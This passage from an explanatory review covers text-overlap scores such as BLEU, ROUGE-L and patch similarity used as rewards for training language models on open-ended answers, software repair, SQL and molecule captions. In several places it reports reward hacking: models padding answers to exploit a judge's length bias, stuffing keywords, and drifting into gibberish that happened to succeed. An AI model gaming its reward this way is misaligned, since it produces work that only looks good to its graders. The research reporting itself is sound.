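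The choice of prompts also affected the results. In shorter runs on 1,000 prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, training on the hardest prompts gave a score of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random prompts and 33.4 for the easiest, which was slightly below the starting model. A very low BLEU score can mean that the model hasn't attempted the task. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B responded to a request for headlines about bio-energy by writing about counting fruit in Python, with a few Korean characters in the middle. Rewarding even crude similarity to a relevant answer can correct that kind of failure.

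### Factual accuracy, writing habits and human judgement

Chang and colleagues measured whether their models' answers were true, which most experiments with overlap rewards don't do. They used VeriScore, a program that extracts the factual claims from an answer and checks each one against web search results. Precision is the share of claims that the search results support. The combined score also accounts for whether the answer contains enough supported claims. All models in the table started from Qwen2.5-7B.

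| Training | FreshQA, precision | FreshQA, combined | LongFact, precision | LongFact, combined | AskHistorians, precision | AskHistorians, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.2 | 45.0 | 82.6 | 81.6 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| Reward model | 56.0 | 60.7 | 81.6 | 87.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 |
| BLEU | 63.9 | 60.5 | 84.9 | 89.0 | 49.4 | 54.2 |

The BLEU-trained model had the highest precision on all three sets of questions. On FreshQA, the model trained with the reward model wrote answers almost twice as long as the BLEU-trained model's, with more supported claims but also more unsupported ones.

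The higher precision is encouraging, but VeriScore checks whether the claims in an answer are supported, not whether they answer the question correctly. When asked the age of the world's oldest verified living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka, who died in 2022, and each gave a different wrong birthday. The BLEU-trained model added that Tanaka had lived through two world wars and seen many technological advances. VeriScore counted at least 13 of the 19 claims in that model's answer as supported, including the claim that Tanaka is the world's oldest living person.

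BLEU training also affected style. On the four benchmarks, the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B averaged 686 tokens per answer, compared with 554 for the reward-model version and 947 for the SFT version, which repeated itself more. The BLEU version used headings, bold type or similar formatting in 71% of answers, compared with 91% for the reward-model version and 48% for the SFT version. It also began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the 3B model did so in 52%. Fewer than 1% of the references contain that word, so BLEU can't have rewarded it directly. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a weak tendency from pretraining. The reward-model versions of the two Qwens started using "Sure!" instead.

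Two of the paper's authors, who had not seen any outputs before, compared answers from the BLEU and reward-model versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 120 prompts. The team hid which model had written each answer and removed openers such as "Certainly!". One annotator judged the BLEU version better or tied in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. The second annotator preferred the reward-model version in the remaining 47.5%, so in those judgments the BLEU version won by at most five percentage points and may have lost. When both annotators had a preference, their agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The test makes a large difference in quality unlikely but is too small to show that the models are equally good.

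### SFT on the same references

The references that BLEU needs can also be used for SFT. In the main experiment, BLEU beat SFT on both Qwen models, but the comparison favoured BLEU because GRPO training had about eight times as many updates. Each GRPO batch contained eight answers to each of four prompts, so one pass over 5,000 prompts took 1,250 updates. Each SFT batch contained 32 prompts, so one pass took only about 156 updates.

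When Chang and colleagues ran SFT for 1,250 updates, it scored 45.8 on Qwen2.5-7B and 37.7 on the 3B model, against 44.6 and 33.8 for BLEU. On Llama the two were level. The extra SFT updates reused the same 5,000 examples and took less compute than GRPO's updates, which required generating 40,000 answers. Chang and colleagues call BLEU "largely competitive" with the longer SFT, which is accurate for two of the models but overstates BLEU's result on the 3B one. They also note that no comparison between such different methods is strictly fair. In translation, too, SFT on the references beat every form of reinforcement learning with BLEU.

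Using BLEU instead of a reward model saves little training time, although saving time and money is supposed to be its main advantage. Chang and colleagues scored an answer in 0.0008 seconds with a fast implementation of BLEU and 0.0393 seconds with the smaller reward model, so BLEU was about 49 times faster. But most training time goes into generating answers, and Jiang and colleagues measured 122 seconds per training step with BLEU and 132 with a reward model of the same size. BLEU's larger saving is the expense of collecting human preferences to train a reward model, but a developer who downloads a public reward model avoids that too.

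### Long references and the limits of imitation

Chang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 hardest prompts, with references from different sources. The lengths below are averages over all 50,000 prompts.

| Reward | Average reference length in tokens | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, original Tulu 3 references | not reported | 45.3 |
| BLEU, five references per prompt | not reported | 44.2 |
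| BLEU, o4-mini references | 400 | 42.9 |
| BLEU, Claude 3.7 Sonnet references | 300 | 42.4 |
| BLEU, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct references | not reported | 41.9 |
| BLEU, DeepSeek-V3 references | 400 | 41.2 |
| BLEU, Gemini 2.5 Pro references | 670 | 34.6 |
| Reward model | none needed | 44.1 |

With Gemini's references, the model scored 34.3, almost the same as before training, probably because the references were too long. The model could write at most 512 tokens in training, so it could not match the length of the average Gemini reference. Against a 670-token reference, the brevity penalty multiplies the score of a complete 300-token answer by 0.29, but that of text cut off mid-sentence at the 512-token limit by 0.73. The reward therefore favours longer, unfinished text over a shorter, complete answer. The original Tulu 3 references did not cause this problem, because the team had removed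 those above 512 tokens. Using five references together also avoided it, because BLEU uses the length of the reference closest in length to the answer.

The strength of the model that wrote the references made little difference, leaving Gemini aside. References by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much weaker model than Claude, worked almost as well as Claude's. Chang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.34 between a source's agreement with people on Chatbot Arena and the score of the resulting model. They call this moderately strong, but five sources are too few to distinguish it from no correlation.

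In one sense, BLEU training is just imitation, because only a copy of the reference reliably earns the maximum reward. SFT has the same target, but it also teaches the model wording it would never have produced, while GRPO only strengthens answers the model generated itself.

As a result, the trained model can outscore the model that wrote its references. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 40.1 across the benchmarks, and the Qwen model trained on its references averaged 41.9. Most of that lead comes from the newer version of ArenaHard, where Qwen scored 11.9 and Llama 5.8. Qwen probably already had enough knowledge to do better than its references and used them mainly to learn how to answer.

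For a single prompt, the quality of the reference still limits BLEU as a reward. BLEU rewards the model for repeating an error in the reference, and it lowers the score of a better answer for being different. This matters more as the model improves, because more of its answers will be better than the references.

### Two other teams test BLEU

Jiang and colleagues compared rewards on 10,000 random prompts with reference answers written by GPT-4o-mini. They tested two pretrained Qwen models and one Llama model that its developer had already instruction-tuned. The scores average five benchmarks of open-ended instruction following. These scores are not comparable with Chang's, partly because the average mixes scales (MT-Bench runs from 1 to 10 here). The last row shows the team's own reward.

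| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, pretrained | Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| BLEU reward | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| SFT on the same prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| Keyword and style reward | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved both pretrained models a great deal, but SFT and training with the reward model improved them more. Training the instruction-tuned Llama with BLEU lowered its score by 1.5 points. SFT on the same references raised the score by 2.2 points, so the references were good enough to improve this model.

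Jiang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they didn't select hard prompts for BLEU as Chang and colleagues had. BLEU did 4.6 points worse with random prompts in Chang's experiments, which is about as far as it trailed SFT in Jiang's. Prompt selection might explain much of the gap on the pretrained models.

Jiang and colleagues also give an example in which both rewards led to a wrong answer. Asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the SFT model correctly replied that the company became Meta Platforms in 2021. The versions of Qwen2.5-3B trained with BLEU and with the reward model both answered no. The BLEU version's reply is long and fluent, and mentions an announcement in October 2021. One example doesn't show how common such errors are.

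Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested the models released by Chang and colleagues. They mainly compared these models with ones that write out their reasoning before answering, but they also trained versions that answer directly, which are a closer comparison. They used the same reward model as Chang and colleagues. WildBench scores here range from −100 to 100, and the other scores from 0 to 100.

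| Model and reward | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard v2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BLEU | −6.5 | 29.5 | 12.8 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | 13.4 | 48.4 | 8.8 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BLEU | −18.5 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | −4.8 | 29.8 | 4.5 | 47.5 |

The reward-model versions are ahead on seven of the eight comparisons, and clearly ahead on at least the four WildBench and AlpacaEval ones. The exception is ArenaHard v2, where Qwen's BLEU version leads. But the training recipes differed in more than the reward, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward alone. Bhaskar and colleagues trained on about 7,500 prompts from real chatbot users, whereas Chang's prompts were mostly writing tasks from a mixed collection.

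### ROUGE-L and BERTScore on long answers

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) report the best-known contrary result in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. Chang also led the work on BLEUBERI. The team trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on about 29,500 prompts. The references average 185 words and came from replies on a Reddit forum for simple explanations, answers by an older OpenAI model, and web documents for which a language model had written prompts.

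They ran GRPO with four answers per prompt and compared four rewards. Two were ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The third was a general reward model with three billion parameters, which does not see the reference. The fourth was their own PrefBERT, a network with only 150 million parameters that reads the reference and the answer together. They trained PrefBERT on 19,000 such pairs with quality ratings $s$ from 1 to 5, so that its output $\hat r$ minimises the average of

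$$\left(\hat r-\frac{s-1}{4}\right)^2$$

PrefBERT is therefore a similarity score too, but one that has learned from human or model ratings which differences from the reference matter.

GPT-4, given the reference answers, rated each model's test answers from 1 to 5. Four of the paper's authors also rated the 3B models' answers to a sample of 150 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

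| Training | 1.5B model, GPT-4 rating | 3B model, GPT-4 rating | 3B model, human rating | 3B model, words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| SFT | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| General reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

GPT-4 rated both models higher after training with either of the two learned rewards than before training, and lower after training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore, with a severe drop for the smaller model.

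Human annotators disagreed with GPT-4, which had ranked the model trained with the general reward model first. They rated the ROUGE-L model far above it and slightly above the starting model. The model trained with the general reward model had learned to write long answers, which were reaching the 1,024-token limit by step 60, and the annotators found them bloated.

The size of PrefBERT's lead over ROUGE-L among human raters is unclear because the reported ratings are inconsistent. PrefBERT's overall rating is 3.36, against 3.31 for ROUGE-L. But its ratings on the three separate datasets are 3.55, 3.60 and 3.50, which can't average 3.36, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. If the separate ratings are right, PrefBERT leads by about a third of a point. Li and colleagues also report that 51% of PrefBERT's answers earned a 4 or 5, against 42% for ROUGE-L, but PrefBERT's share is above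 51% on every dataset, so 51% can't be the average either.

The disagreement over the long-winded model is a warning about every score from a language model judge, including the benchmark averages for BLEUBERI. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

$$\text{score}=\text{true quality}+\text{bias}+\text{noise}$$

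where the bias includes a liking for long answers. If the reward model and the judge share a bias, the judge will count its exploitation as progress. An overlap reward has no such bias in common with the judge, so judge-based benchmarks may understate how well it does relative to a reward model.

The ROUGE-L model still had faults. It repeated 8.6% of its word pairs, against 4.7% for the starting model. Asked to categorise machine learning, language processing and robotics, it gave a stock definition of each and no categories. A noisy training signal seems a better explanation than the weak signal that Li and colleagues suggest. They base their explanation on the average ROUGE-L reward, which rose by only 0.05 during training, but under GRPO even tiny differences in reward produce full-sized updates. Nobody can predict how a particular Reddit user will explain echoes, so luck largely determines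 which of four answers shares the most words with that explanation. Stock phrases are then a safe choice, as common words were in storytelling.

Training with PrefBERT doesn't guarantee correct answers either. For the prompt "Who is Jagadeesh Kanna?", the PrefBERT-trained model described the founder of an online furniture company, while the reference answer described a film actor. Li and colleagues present the model's answer as an example of better instruction following and praise its depth, but don't discuss which description is true.

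BERTScore also did badly on a task where content was easy to check. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports experiments on reconstructing a text from a language model's internal activity. The researchers trained on pairs of better and worse reconstructions, chosen by BERTScore in one run and by a language model judge in another. They measured how many questions about the original text could be answered from the reconstructions. Training on BERTScore's choices slightly lowered that number, whereas training on the judge's choices raised it substantially, even though BERTScore fell.

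### Why the results differ

The choice of overlap score is probably not the main reason. In Chang and colleagues' tests, BERTScore and BLEU both scored 44.2 when used as rewards with five references. In Li's experiments, BERTScore lowered GPT-4's ratings of both models. ROUGE-L may be somewhat worse than BLEU, since a reward combining the two scored 41.6 in Chang's tests, though this was still well above the starting model's 34.3.

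The starting model looks more important. Chang and colleagues deliberately avoided instruction-tuned models, while Li and colleagues used only those. Jiang and colleagues tried both kinds, and using BLEU as the reward raised the two pretrained models' scores by 14 and 20 points but lowered the instruction-tuned model's score. A pretrained model may ignore the question, ramble or fail to stop, and comparing its answers with almost any sensible reference will expose those faults. An instruction-tuned model rarely has them, so the reward mostly has to distinguish good answers from slightly better ones, which word overlap does poorly. Jiang's instruction-tuned model was also the only Llama in the comparison, so the model family could partly explain the difference.

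The quality of the references relative to the model also differed. In Li's study, SFT lowered GPT-4's rating of the 3B model from 3.59 to 2.59, which suggests that many references were worse than what the model could already write. The rating fell from 3.90 to 2.19 on Reddit prompts, but only from 3.75 to 3.32 on prompts with answers by OpenAI's older model. When asked why scientists see the Big Bang as a singular event, the SFT model began "We don't know", which sounds like a casual forum reply. ROUGE-L pulled the 3B model towards the same references but did much less harm, presumably because GRPO could only choose among the model's own answers.

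Prompt selection and group size may have contributed. Chang and colleagues chose prompts on which the model did badly and compared eight answers to each. Li and colleagues did not select for difficulty and compared four, which makes the group average a noisier baseline. Training an instruction-tuned and a pretrained version of the same model on both sets of references, with everything else fixed, would separate the main explanations, but none of these teams did this.

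Combining BLEU with a reward model did not improve training in Chang's experiments, although it had helped in translation. The combined score agreed with Chatbot Arena users more often than either score alone. But in matching runs on 1,000 prompts, training with the combined reward gave a benchmark average of 43.9, compared with 45.3 for BLEU alone and 44.1 for the reward model alone.

### Comparing only the important words

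Jiang and colleagues' own reward keeps the reference but ignores most of its words. A language model first lists the key points that an answer to the prompt must cover. For each point, it then picks short keywords from the reference. Together they make up about 15% of the reference's text. The content reward is

$$r_c=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{LCS}(K_m,\hat K_m)}{\max(|K_m|,|\hat K_m|)}$$

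where $M$ is the number of key points, $K_m$ is the list of keywords for point $m$ in the order in which they occur in the reference, and $\hat K_m$ is the list of those same keywords as they occur in the answer. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, as in ROUGE-L. The full reward averages this with a style score from small programs that check features such as length and formatting.

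The denominator prevents keyword stuffing. If the reference has two keywords and an answer uses each one three times, the answer covers every keyword but scores 2/6. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded plain coverage instead, the 3B model collected keywords by writing very long answers, and its benchmark average fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

The choice of words also mattered. Replacing the keywords with randomly chosen words gave an average of 27.0. The content reward without the style checks scored 28.3, close to the reward model's 28.8 and well above BLEU's 23.8. The style checks alone scored 18.1.

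On the constructed lactate example, this reward would do better than BLEU but would still not separate the wrong answer from the correct paraphrase. If the keywords are "conjugate base" and "lactic acid", both under one key point, each answer contains one keyword and scores 0.5. The wrong answer is "the molecule is the conjugate acid of lactic acid", which scores 0.82 under BLEU-2, and the correct paraphrase is "this is lactate, lactic acid after losing a proton".

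## Text similarity as the reward for writing code

Judging whether a translation or a long answer is right takes a person, or a model standing in for one, but a computer can check code by running it. Programmers already write unit tests, which run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. This makes code useful for measuring how much similarity to a reference solution differs from correctness. The two differ a lot, yet models trained only to resemble human bug fixes have learned to fix more bugs.

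### BLEU scores of working and broken programs

Researchers used to grade generated code mostly by comparing it with a reference solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested how well BLEU grades code this way. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT models, which they named Codex, on public Python code and wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. They sampled solutions from the 12-billion-parameter Codex, ran the tests, and computed each solution's BLEU score against the reference.

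On each problem, the scores of passing and failing solutions overlapped heavily, and failing solutions often scored higher than passing ones. Chen and colleagues plotted only four randomly chosen problems and gave no overall figure for the overlap. They concluded that optimising BLEU is not equivalent to optimising correctness, though they didn't train a model on BLEU.

GRPO also compares answers to the same prompt, so these distributions show how well a BLEU reward could separate working programs from broken ones. If the two distributions were identical, the reward would not favour working programs. If they overlap only partly, some signal remains. For example, if a working program outscores a broken one in 60% of pairs, then in a group of one working and one broken program, the working one gets an advantage of +1 in 60% of cases and −1 in 40%, which averages +0.2. A reward based on reliable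 tests would give it +1 every time. Training on BLEU would still push the model towards working programs, but more weakly, and only as long as the 60% rate held.

The following made-up example shows how broken code can get a high score. The program tests whether a whole number is even by checking that dividing it by 2 leaves no remainder.

```python
def is_even(number):
    return number % 2 == 0
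```

Changing the final 0 to 1 makes the function wrong for every whole number, but the broken version still has a BLEU of 0.90 if each name, number, operator and punctuation mark counts as one token, for 12 in total. A correct version with `return not number % 2` as its second line scores 0.64. At the end of a 100-token function, the same one-character error would leave BLEU at 0.99.

### SWE-RL: rewarding resemblance to a developer's patch

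In 2025, Meta researchers used resemblance as the reward for a harder task, repairing real software. Their method, SWE-RL, learns from changes that developers merged into public projects. Each training example has an issue (a bug report or a request), the full contents of the relevant files, and the developer's patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. The model reasons about the issue and writes its own edits, and a program converts them into a patch $p$. With $p^*$ as the developer's patch, the reward is

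$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the output is malformed}\\[4pt] \dfrac{2M}{|p|+|p^*|} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $|p|$ and $|p^*|$ are the lengths of the patches in characters and $M$ is the number of matching characters. To find the matches, a standard Python tool called SequenceMatcher looks for the longest stretch of text that both patches share, then repeats the search on the text before and after it. The fraction has the same form as ROUGE-L, with characters in place of words.

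After this training, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters solved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real, human-checked software issues. This is better evidence than most of the gains in earlier sections, because the benchmark scores a patch by running the project's tests rather than by measuring its similarity to the developer's patch.

The Meta team also tried an all-or-nothing reward, which gave 1 for an exact copy of the developer's patch and 0 for any other well-formed patch. When the prompt contained the files that needed editing, the model trained on graded similarity repaired about 35% of the issues, compared with about 29% for the model trained on the all-or-nothing reward. Exact copies were so rare that the all-or-nothing reward still averaged close to zero at the end of training, so most groups of samples would have given the model little to learn from.

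### How resemblance can produce working patches

If the second line of the even-number function were a whole patch, SWE-RL's formula would give the broken version 0.95 and the correct alternative 0.79. In a group of just these two, GRPO would reinforce the broken one. If the group also contained a malformed answer, with a reward of −1, the advantages would be −1.41 for the malformed answer, +0.80 for the broken patch and +0.61 for the correct one. The update would then favour both well-formed patches, and only well-formed patches can work.

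The similarity score also depends on where the model edits the code. A patch includes the lines it removes, so changing the right lines earns part of the reward even if the new code is wrong, while changing the wrong file earns little. A model that learns to find the bug will fix more bugs, provided it already writes reasonable code. However, the reward is poor at distinguishing a working edit from a broken one in the same place.

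A correct patch that differs from the developer's earns reward only for the text the two share. Suppose a developer stops a crash by rejecting bad input when it arrives, and the model instead makes the later code handle it. Both fixes may work, but they change different files and share little text. If the other patches in the group edit the same lines as the developer, even badly, the working patch can score below the group average, and training then makes the model less likely to produce it.

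### Text similarity against a model's judgement

Testing patches during training requires rebuilding each project's software environment and running it in isolation, thousands of times. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from NVIDIA, reports that this had limited earlier work to about 10,000 training examples. The NVIDIA team therefore compared two rewards that need no execution, using the same 14-billion-parameter model. The first was text similarity, as in SWE-RL. The second was the probability that another model, Kimi-Dev-72B, gave to "yes" when asked whether the generated patch and the reference patch meant the same. Both rewards were −1 for patches that a program could not parse and 0 for patches that left the code unchanged.

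The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench issues that each model resolved, with four attempts per issue. In the first two columns of results, the prompt contained the files that needed editing. In the last two, it contained four files that an automatic search had picked.

| Reward | Right files, average attempt | Right files, at least one of four | Searched files, average attempt | Searched files, at least one of four |
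|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.7 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 54.4 |
| Text similarity | 42.6 | 57.0 | 41.2 | 54.0 |
| Text similarity, zero below 0.5 | 42.8 | 58.0 | 41.6 | 55.2 |
| Model's judgement | 43.0 | 58.6 | 42.3 | 56.4 |
| Model's judgement, zero below 0.5 | 42.9 | 57.0 | 42.1 | 56.8 |

Rewarding text similarity raised the average attempt's score by 0.9 points with the right files and by 2.4 points with files found by search. The judge did slightly better, but its lead was two to six issues out of 500, which could easily be due to chance.

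With files found by search, rewarding plain text similarity did not raise the share of issues that the model solved at least once in four attempts. The model only became more reliable on issues it could already sometimes solve. That looks like the sharpening Choshen and colleagues found in translation, although with the right files the share rose by 1.2 points.

Setting every text similarity below 0.5 to zero improved all four results a little, but this did not consistently help the judge. The NVIDIA team concluded that low text similarity gives unreliable guidance. This makes sense because a patch with little matching text may be a wrong fix or a correct one written differently, and the reward does not distinguish between them.

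### Overlap beside execution in Reasoning-SQL

Database queries take far fewer computing resources to run than whole software projects. *Reasoning-SQL* (Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues, 2025) trained models to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The main reward depended on whether the model's query returned the same results as the reference query when both were run. A nearly correct query and a completely wrong one both score 0, so the team added smaller rewards for partial success.

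One of these was an overlap score, the number of token pairs that the two queries share divided by the number of distinct pairs in either:

$$r_{\text{n-gram}}=\frac{|B\cap B^*|}{|B\cup B^*|}$$

where $B$ and $B^*$ are the sets of adjacent token pairs in the model's query and the reference. Others rewarded valid syntax, using the same tables and columns as the reference, and following the output format. A language model also graded the queries that returned wrong results. Execution had a weight of 3, the language model judge 2, and everything else 1.

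The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with GRPO on about 8,000 questions from the BIRD dataset, adding rewards one at a time. The table gives the overlap between the model's query and the reference query, and the share of BIRD's 1,534 development questions for which the model's query returned the right result.

| Training | Token-pair overlap | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.09 | 58.73 |
| SFT on reference queries | 59.54 | 61.53 |
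| Execution only | 57.62 | 62.32 |
| Execution, syntax | 58.34 | 62.84 |
| Execution, syntax, tables and columns | 58.34 | 63.10 |
| The same plus n-gram overlap | 62.26 | 63.75 |
| Judge only | 58.10 | 63.75 |
| All rewards | 61.18 | 64.01 |

Adding the n-gram reward raised overlap by 3.92 points and correct results by 0.65 points, or ten questions. A different random seed could plausibly change the number of correct results by that much. The judge-only model got exactly as many questions right with four points less overlap. SFT produced more overlap than the execution reward but fewer correct results. The n-gram reward therefore mostly taught the model the reference's wording.

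Text similarity probably did little harm either, because the reward for correct execution outweighed it. Pourreza and colleagues say they chose the weights so that no wrong query could outscore a correct one, but that depends on the judge being strict. The judge grades only wrong queries, and its full marks add at least 2 points, which cuts the 3-point lead a correct query gets from execution to 1 or less. Matching the reference query's wording, tables and columns adds up to 2 points, so a wrong query that nearly copies the reference could then outscore a correct one written very differently.

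Training on references alone (SFT) did badly on other databases. On Spider, a separate benchmark, SFT lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 77.9% to 68.1%, while training with all the rewards raised it to 78.7%. In instruction following, SFT usually matched or beat a BLEU reward, but here reinforcement learning also used feedback from running the code to correct the model.

Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, argue that the n-gram reward gives right and wrong conditions for joining two tables nearly the same score, because the queries differ by only a few tokens. This also happens with other conditions. In one of their examples, a user asks how many female students are enrolled, and the database stores the value as "F". Suppose the reference is `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM students WHERE gender = 'F'`. A query that looks for "Female" instead returns the wrong count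 but scores 0.75, because the two queries share six of the eight distinct token pairs they contain between them (splitting at spaces).

Execution rewards also miss some errors. A query that joins an unnecessary table but still returns the right count gets the full reward, although it is slower and may break when the database changes. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues ran a simulation in which such errors never changed the output. After 2,000 steps of GRPO with only an execution reward, the rate of these errors was still 20%, while the rate of errors that usually changed the output had fallen from 30% to 0.4%. An n-gram reward would penalize the unnecessary join, but it would also penalize a harmless rewrite.

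### Tests and similarity in current training

Tests have largely replaced text similarity as the reward for code that can be run. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard recipe for training software agents, which are models that edit and run code over many steps: the reward is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. *Nemotron-Cascade* uses the same rule for contest programming, although it uses text similarity as the reward for repairing software projects.

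This reward is as sparse as exact match, but developers now tend to use execution to give partial credit as well. Rewarding the share of tests passed can give too much weight to easy functions, because a hundred trivial tests may cover one function and a single hard test another. Xu and colleagues therefore group tests that reject the same patches and give more weight to groups that few patches pass. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a stepped reward for repair, with 0 for an invalid patch, 0.1 for a valid one that fails a selected test, and 0.2 for one that passes it but fails the official suite. For SQL, *Think2SQL* reports that a graded reward based on execution outperformed both an all-or-nothing one and earlier reward designs.

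Meta later gave similarity a secondary role. In *CWM* (2025), the report on its later open-weights coding model, a patch gets a reward of 1 if it passes all the hidden tests. A failing patch gets 0 if its similarity to the developer's patch is above 0.5, and −1 otherwise. A working patch therefore gets the full reward however it is written, while similarity gives the model something to learn from on issues it cannot yet solve. The Meta team says this helped in early experiments by encouraging the model to find the bug more precisely, but gives no figures.

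Testing the final patch did not keep the rest of the model's text readable. The team used no KL penalty, and gibberish increased late in training when attempts containing it happened to succeed. The team stopped this by discarding any attempt with a token that was both rare and improbable.

Text similarity remains the main reward where tests are missing, as they often are for security flaws. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends it for that case and execution for ordinary repair. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) reports that a reward for similar meaning led to a CodeBLEU score 7.67% higher, in relative terms, than a BLEU reward did. CodeBLEU is a version of BLEU that measures similarity to reference code, so the result doesn't show that the model closed more security holes. *SWE-RM* (2025) instead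 trains a reward model to score an agent's whole attempt without running any tests.

None of these papers trains the same model once on text similarity alone and once on tests alone, then compares how many problems each version solves. NVIDIA's comparison has no run with tests, and Reasoning-SQL has no run with only the n-gram reward. NVIDIA's final 14-billion-parameter model, trained for repair on the judge's similarity score, resolved 43.1% of SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by running its patches, resolved 42.2%. The two models differ in size, starting model and data, so their similar results are weak evidence about which reward works better. NVIDIA has since added tests for this task too. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a further training stage in which the model works inside a running copy of each project, makes 64 attempts at each issue and receives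 a reward based on execution.

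## Overlap scores as the reward for describing molecules

A description of a molecule, unlike a story, can be right or wrong, because an expert can compare it with the molecule's definite structure. But a computer can't test the description by running it, as it can with code. In 2025, two teams used overlap scores as the reward to train models to describe molecules. Both raised the scores, but neither reports whether more of the descriptions became correct. In one case, SFT alone had already reached almost the same score.

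### Captions made of stock phrases

In molecule captioning, a model receives a molecule as a string and writes a short description of it. The string is usually written in SMILES, a notation for atoms and bonds, or in SELFIES, a similar notation in which every string decodes to a valid molecule. The standard dataset, ChEBI-20, has 33,010 pairs of molecules and descriptions. Researchers usually train on 80% of the pairs and keep 10% each for validation and testing.

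Most of the descriptions follow a template. They start with "The molecule is a" and the name of a chemical class, and continue with phrases such as "It has a role as", "It derives from" and "It is a conjugate base of". One reference reads "The molecule is the stable isotope of potassium with relative atomic mass 38.963707." Lu, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *MoleculeQA* that the captioning model BioT5 wrote the same sentence with tellurium in place of potassium and 124.904425 as the mass. The element and the mass are both wrong, but 11 of the 13 words match, so the caption has a BLEU-2 of 0.80 and a ROUGE-L of 0.85.

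A model can pick up much of this wording from a few examples. In *Improving Large Molecular Language Model via Relation-aware Multimodal Collaboration* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026), adding examples to GPT-4's prompt raised its captioning BLEU from 0.8 to 27.0 out of 100. *LlaSMol* (2024) reports a smaller rise on other data, from 9.5 to 21.4 in BLEU-2 with five examples. So few examples can't teach GPT-4 much chemistry, so most of the gain probably comes from learning the template. *LlaSMol* also warns that text scores measure similarity to the reference, not necessarily chemical correctness.

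Lu and colleagues tested how far the two diverge. They had three models describe 100 molecules from the ChEBI-20 test set, and two experts compared the captions with the references on four aspects. The table shows how many of the aspects in the references each model described correctly.

| Model | Structure | Property | Application | Source | All aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolT5 | 34 of 97 | 3 of 8 | 8 of 30 | 30 of 60 | 38% |
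| MoMu | 34 of 97 | 3 of 8 | 9 of 30 | 33 of 60 | 41% |
| BioT5 | 35 of 97 | 3 of 8 | 9 of 30 | 31 of 60 | 40% |

BLEU-2 rose by 17.6% across these models, but accuracy stayed at about 40%. Almost two-thirds of the descriptions were wrong about structure, which a captioning model should be able to read from its input. None of these models had trained on an overlap reward, but the result shows that BLEU-2 can rise substantially without any gain in accuracy.

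### Six scores in one reward

In *MolReasoner*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, to reason about a molecule before describing it. They began with SFT on reasoning written by GPT-4o. For each molecule, GPT-4o received the SELFIES string, a list of structural fragments and simple facts such as the number of rings. The published prompt also includes the caption, so GPT-4o was explaining a known answer rather than working one out. About 18,000 captioning examples remained after filtering.

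The team then ran GRPO with eight captions per molecule and the reward

$$R=\begin{cases}0.5+1.5\,\bar s & \text{if the format is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar s$ is the mean of BLEU-2, BLEU-4, METEOR, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. The format is correct if the caption is enclosed in answer tags. When every caption in a group has the right format, GRPO's standardisation cancels both the 0.5 and the 1.5, so only differences in $\bar s$ affect the training.

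Zhao and colleagues added the parts of the reward one at a time. In the table, each row that starts with a plus sign also includes the rewards in the rows above it. Each score is the average of three runs, and the last column is the mean of the six scores.

| Reward | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (warm-up only) | 0.3829 | 0.2695 | 0.4179 | 0.4977 | 0.3104 | 0.4312 | 0.385 |
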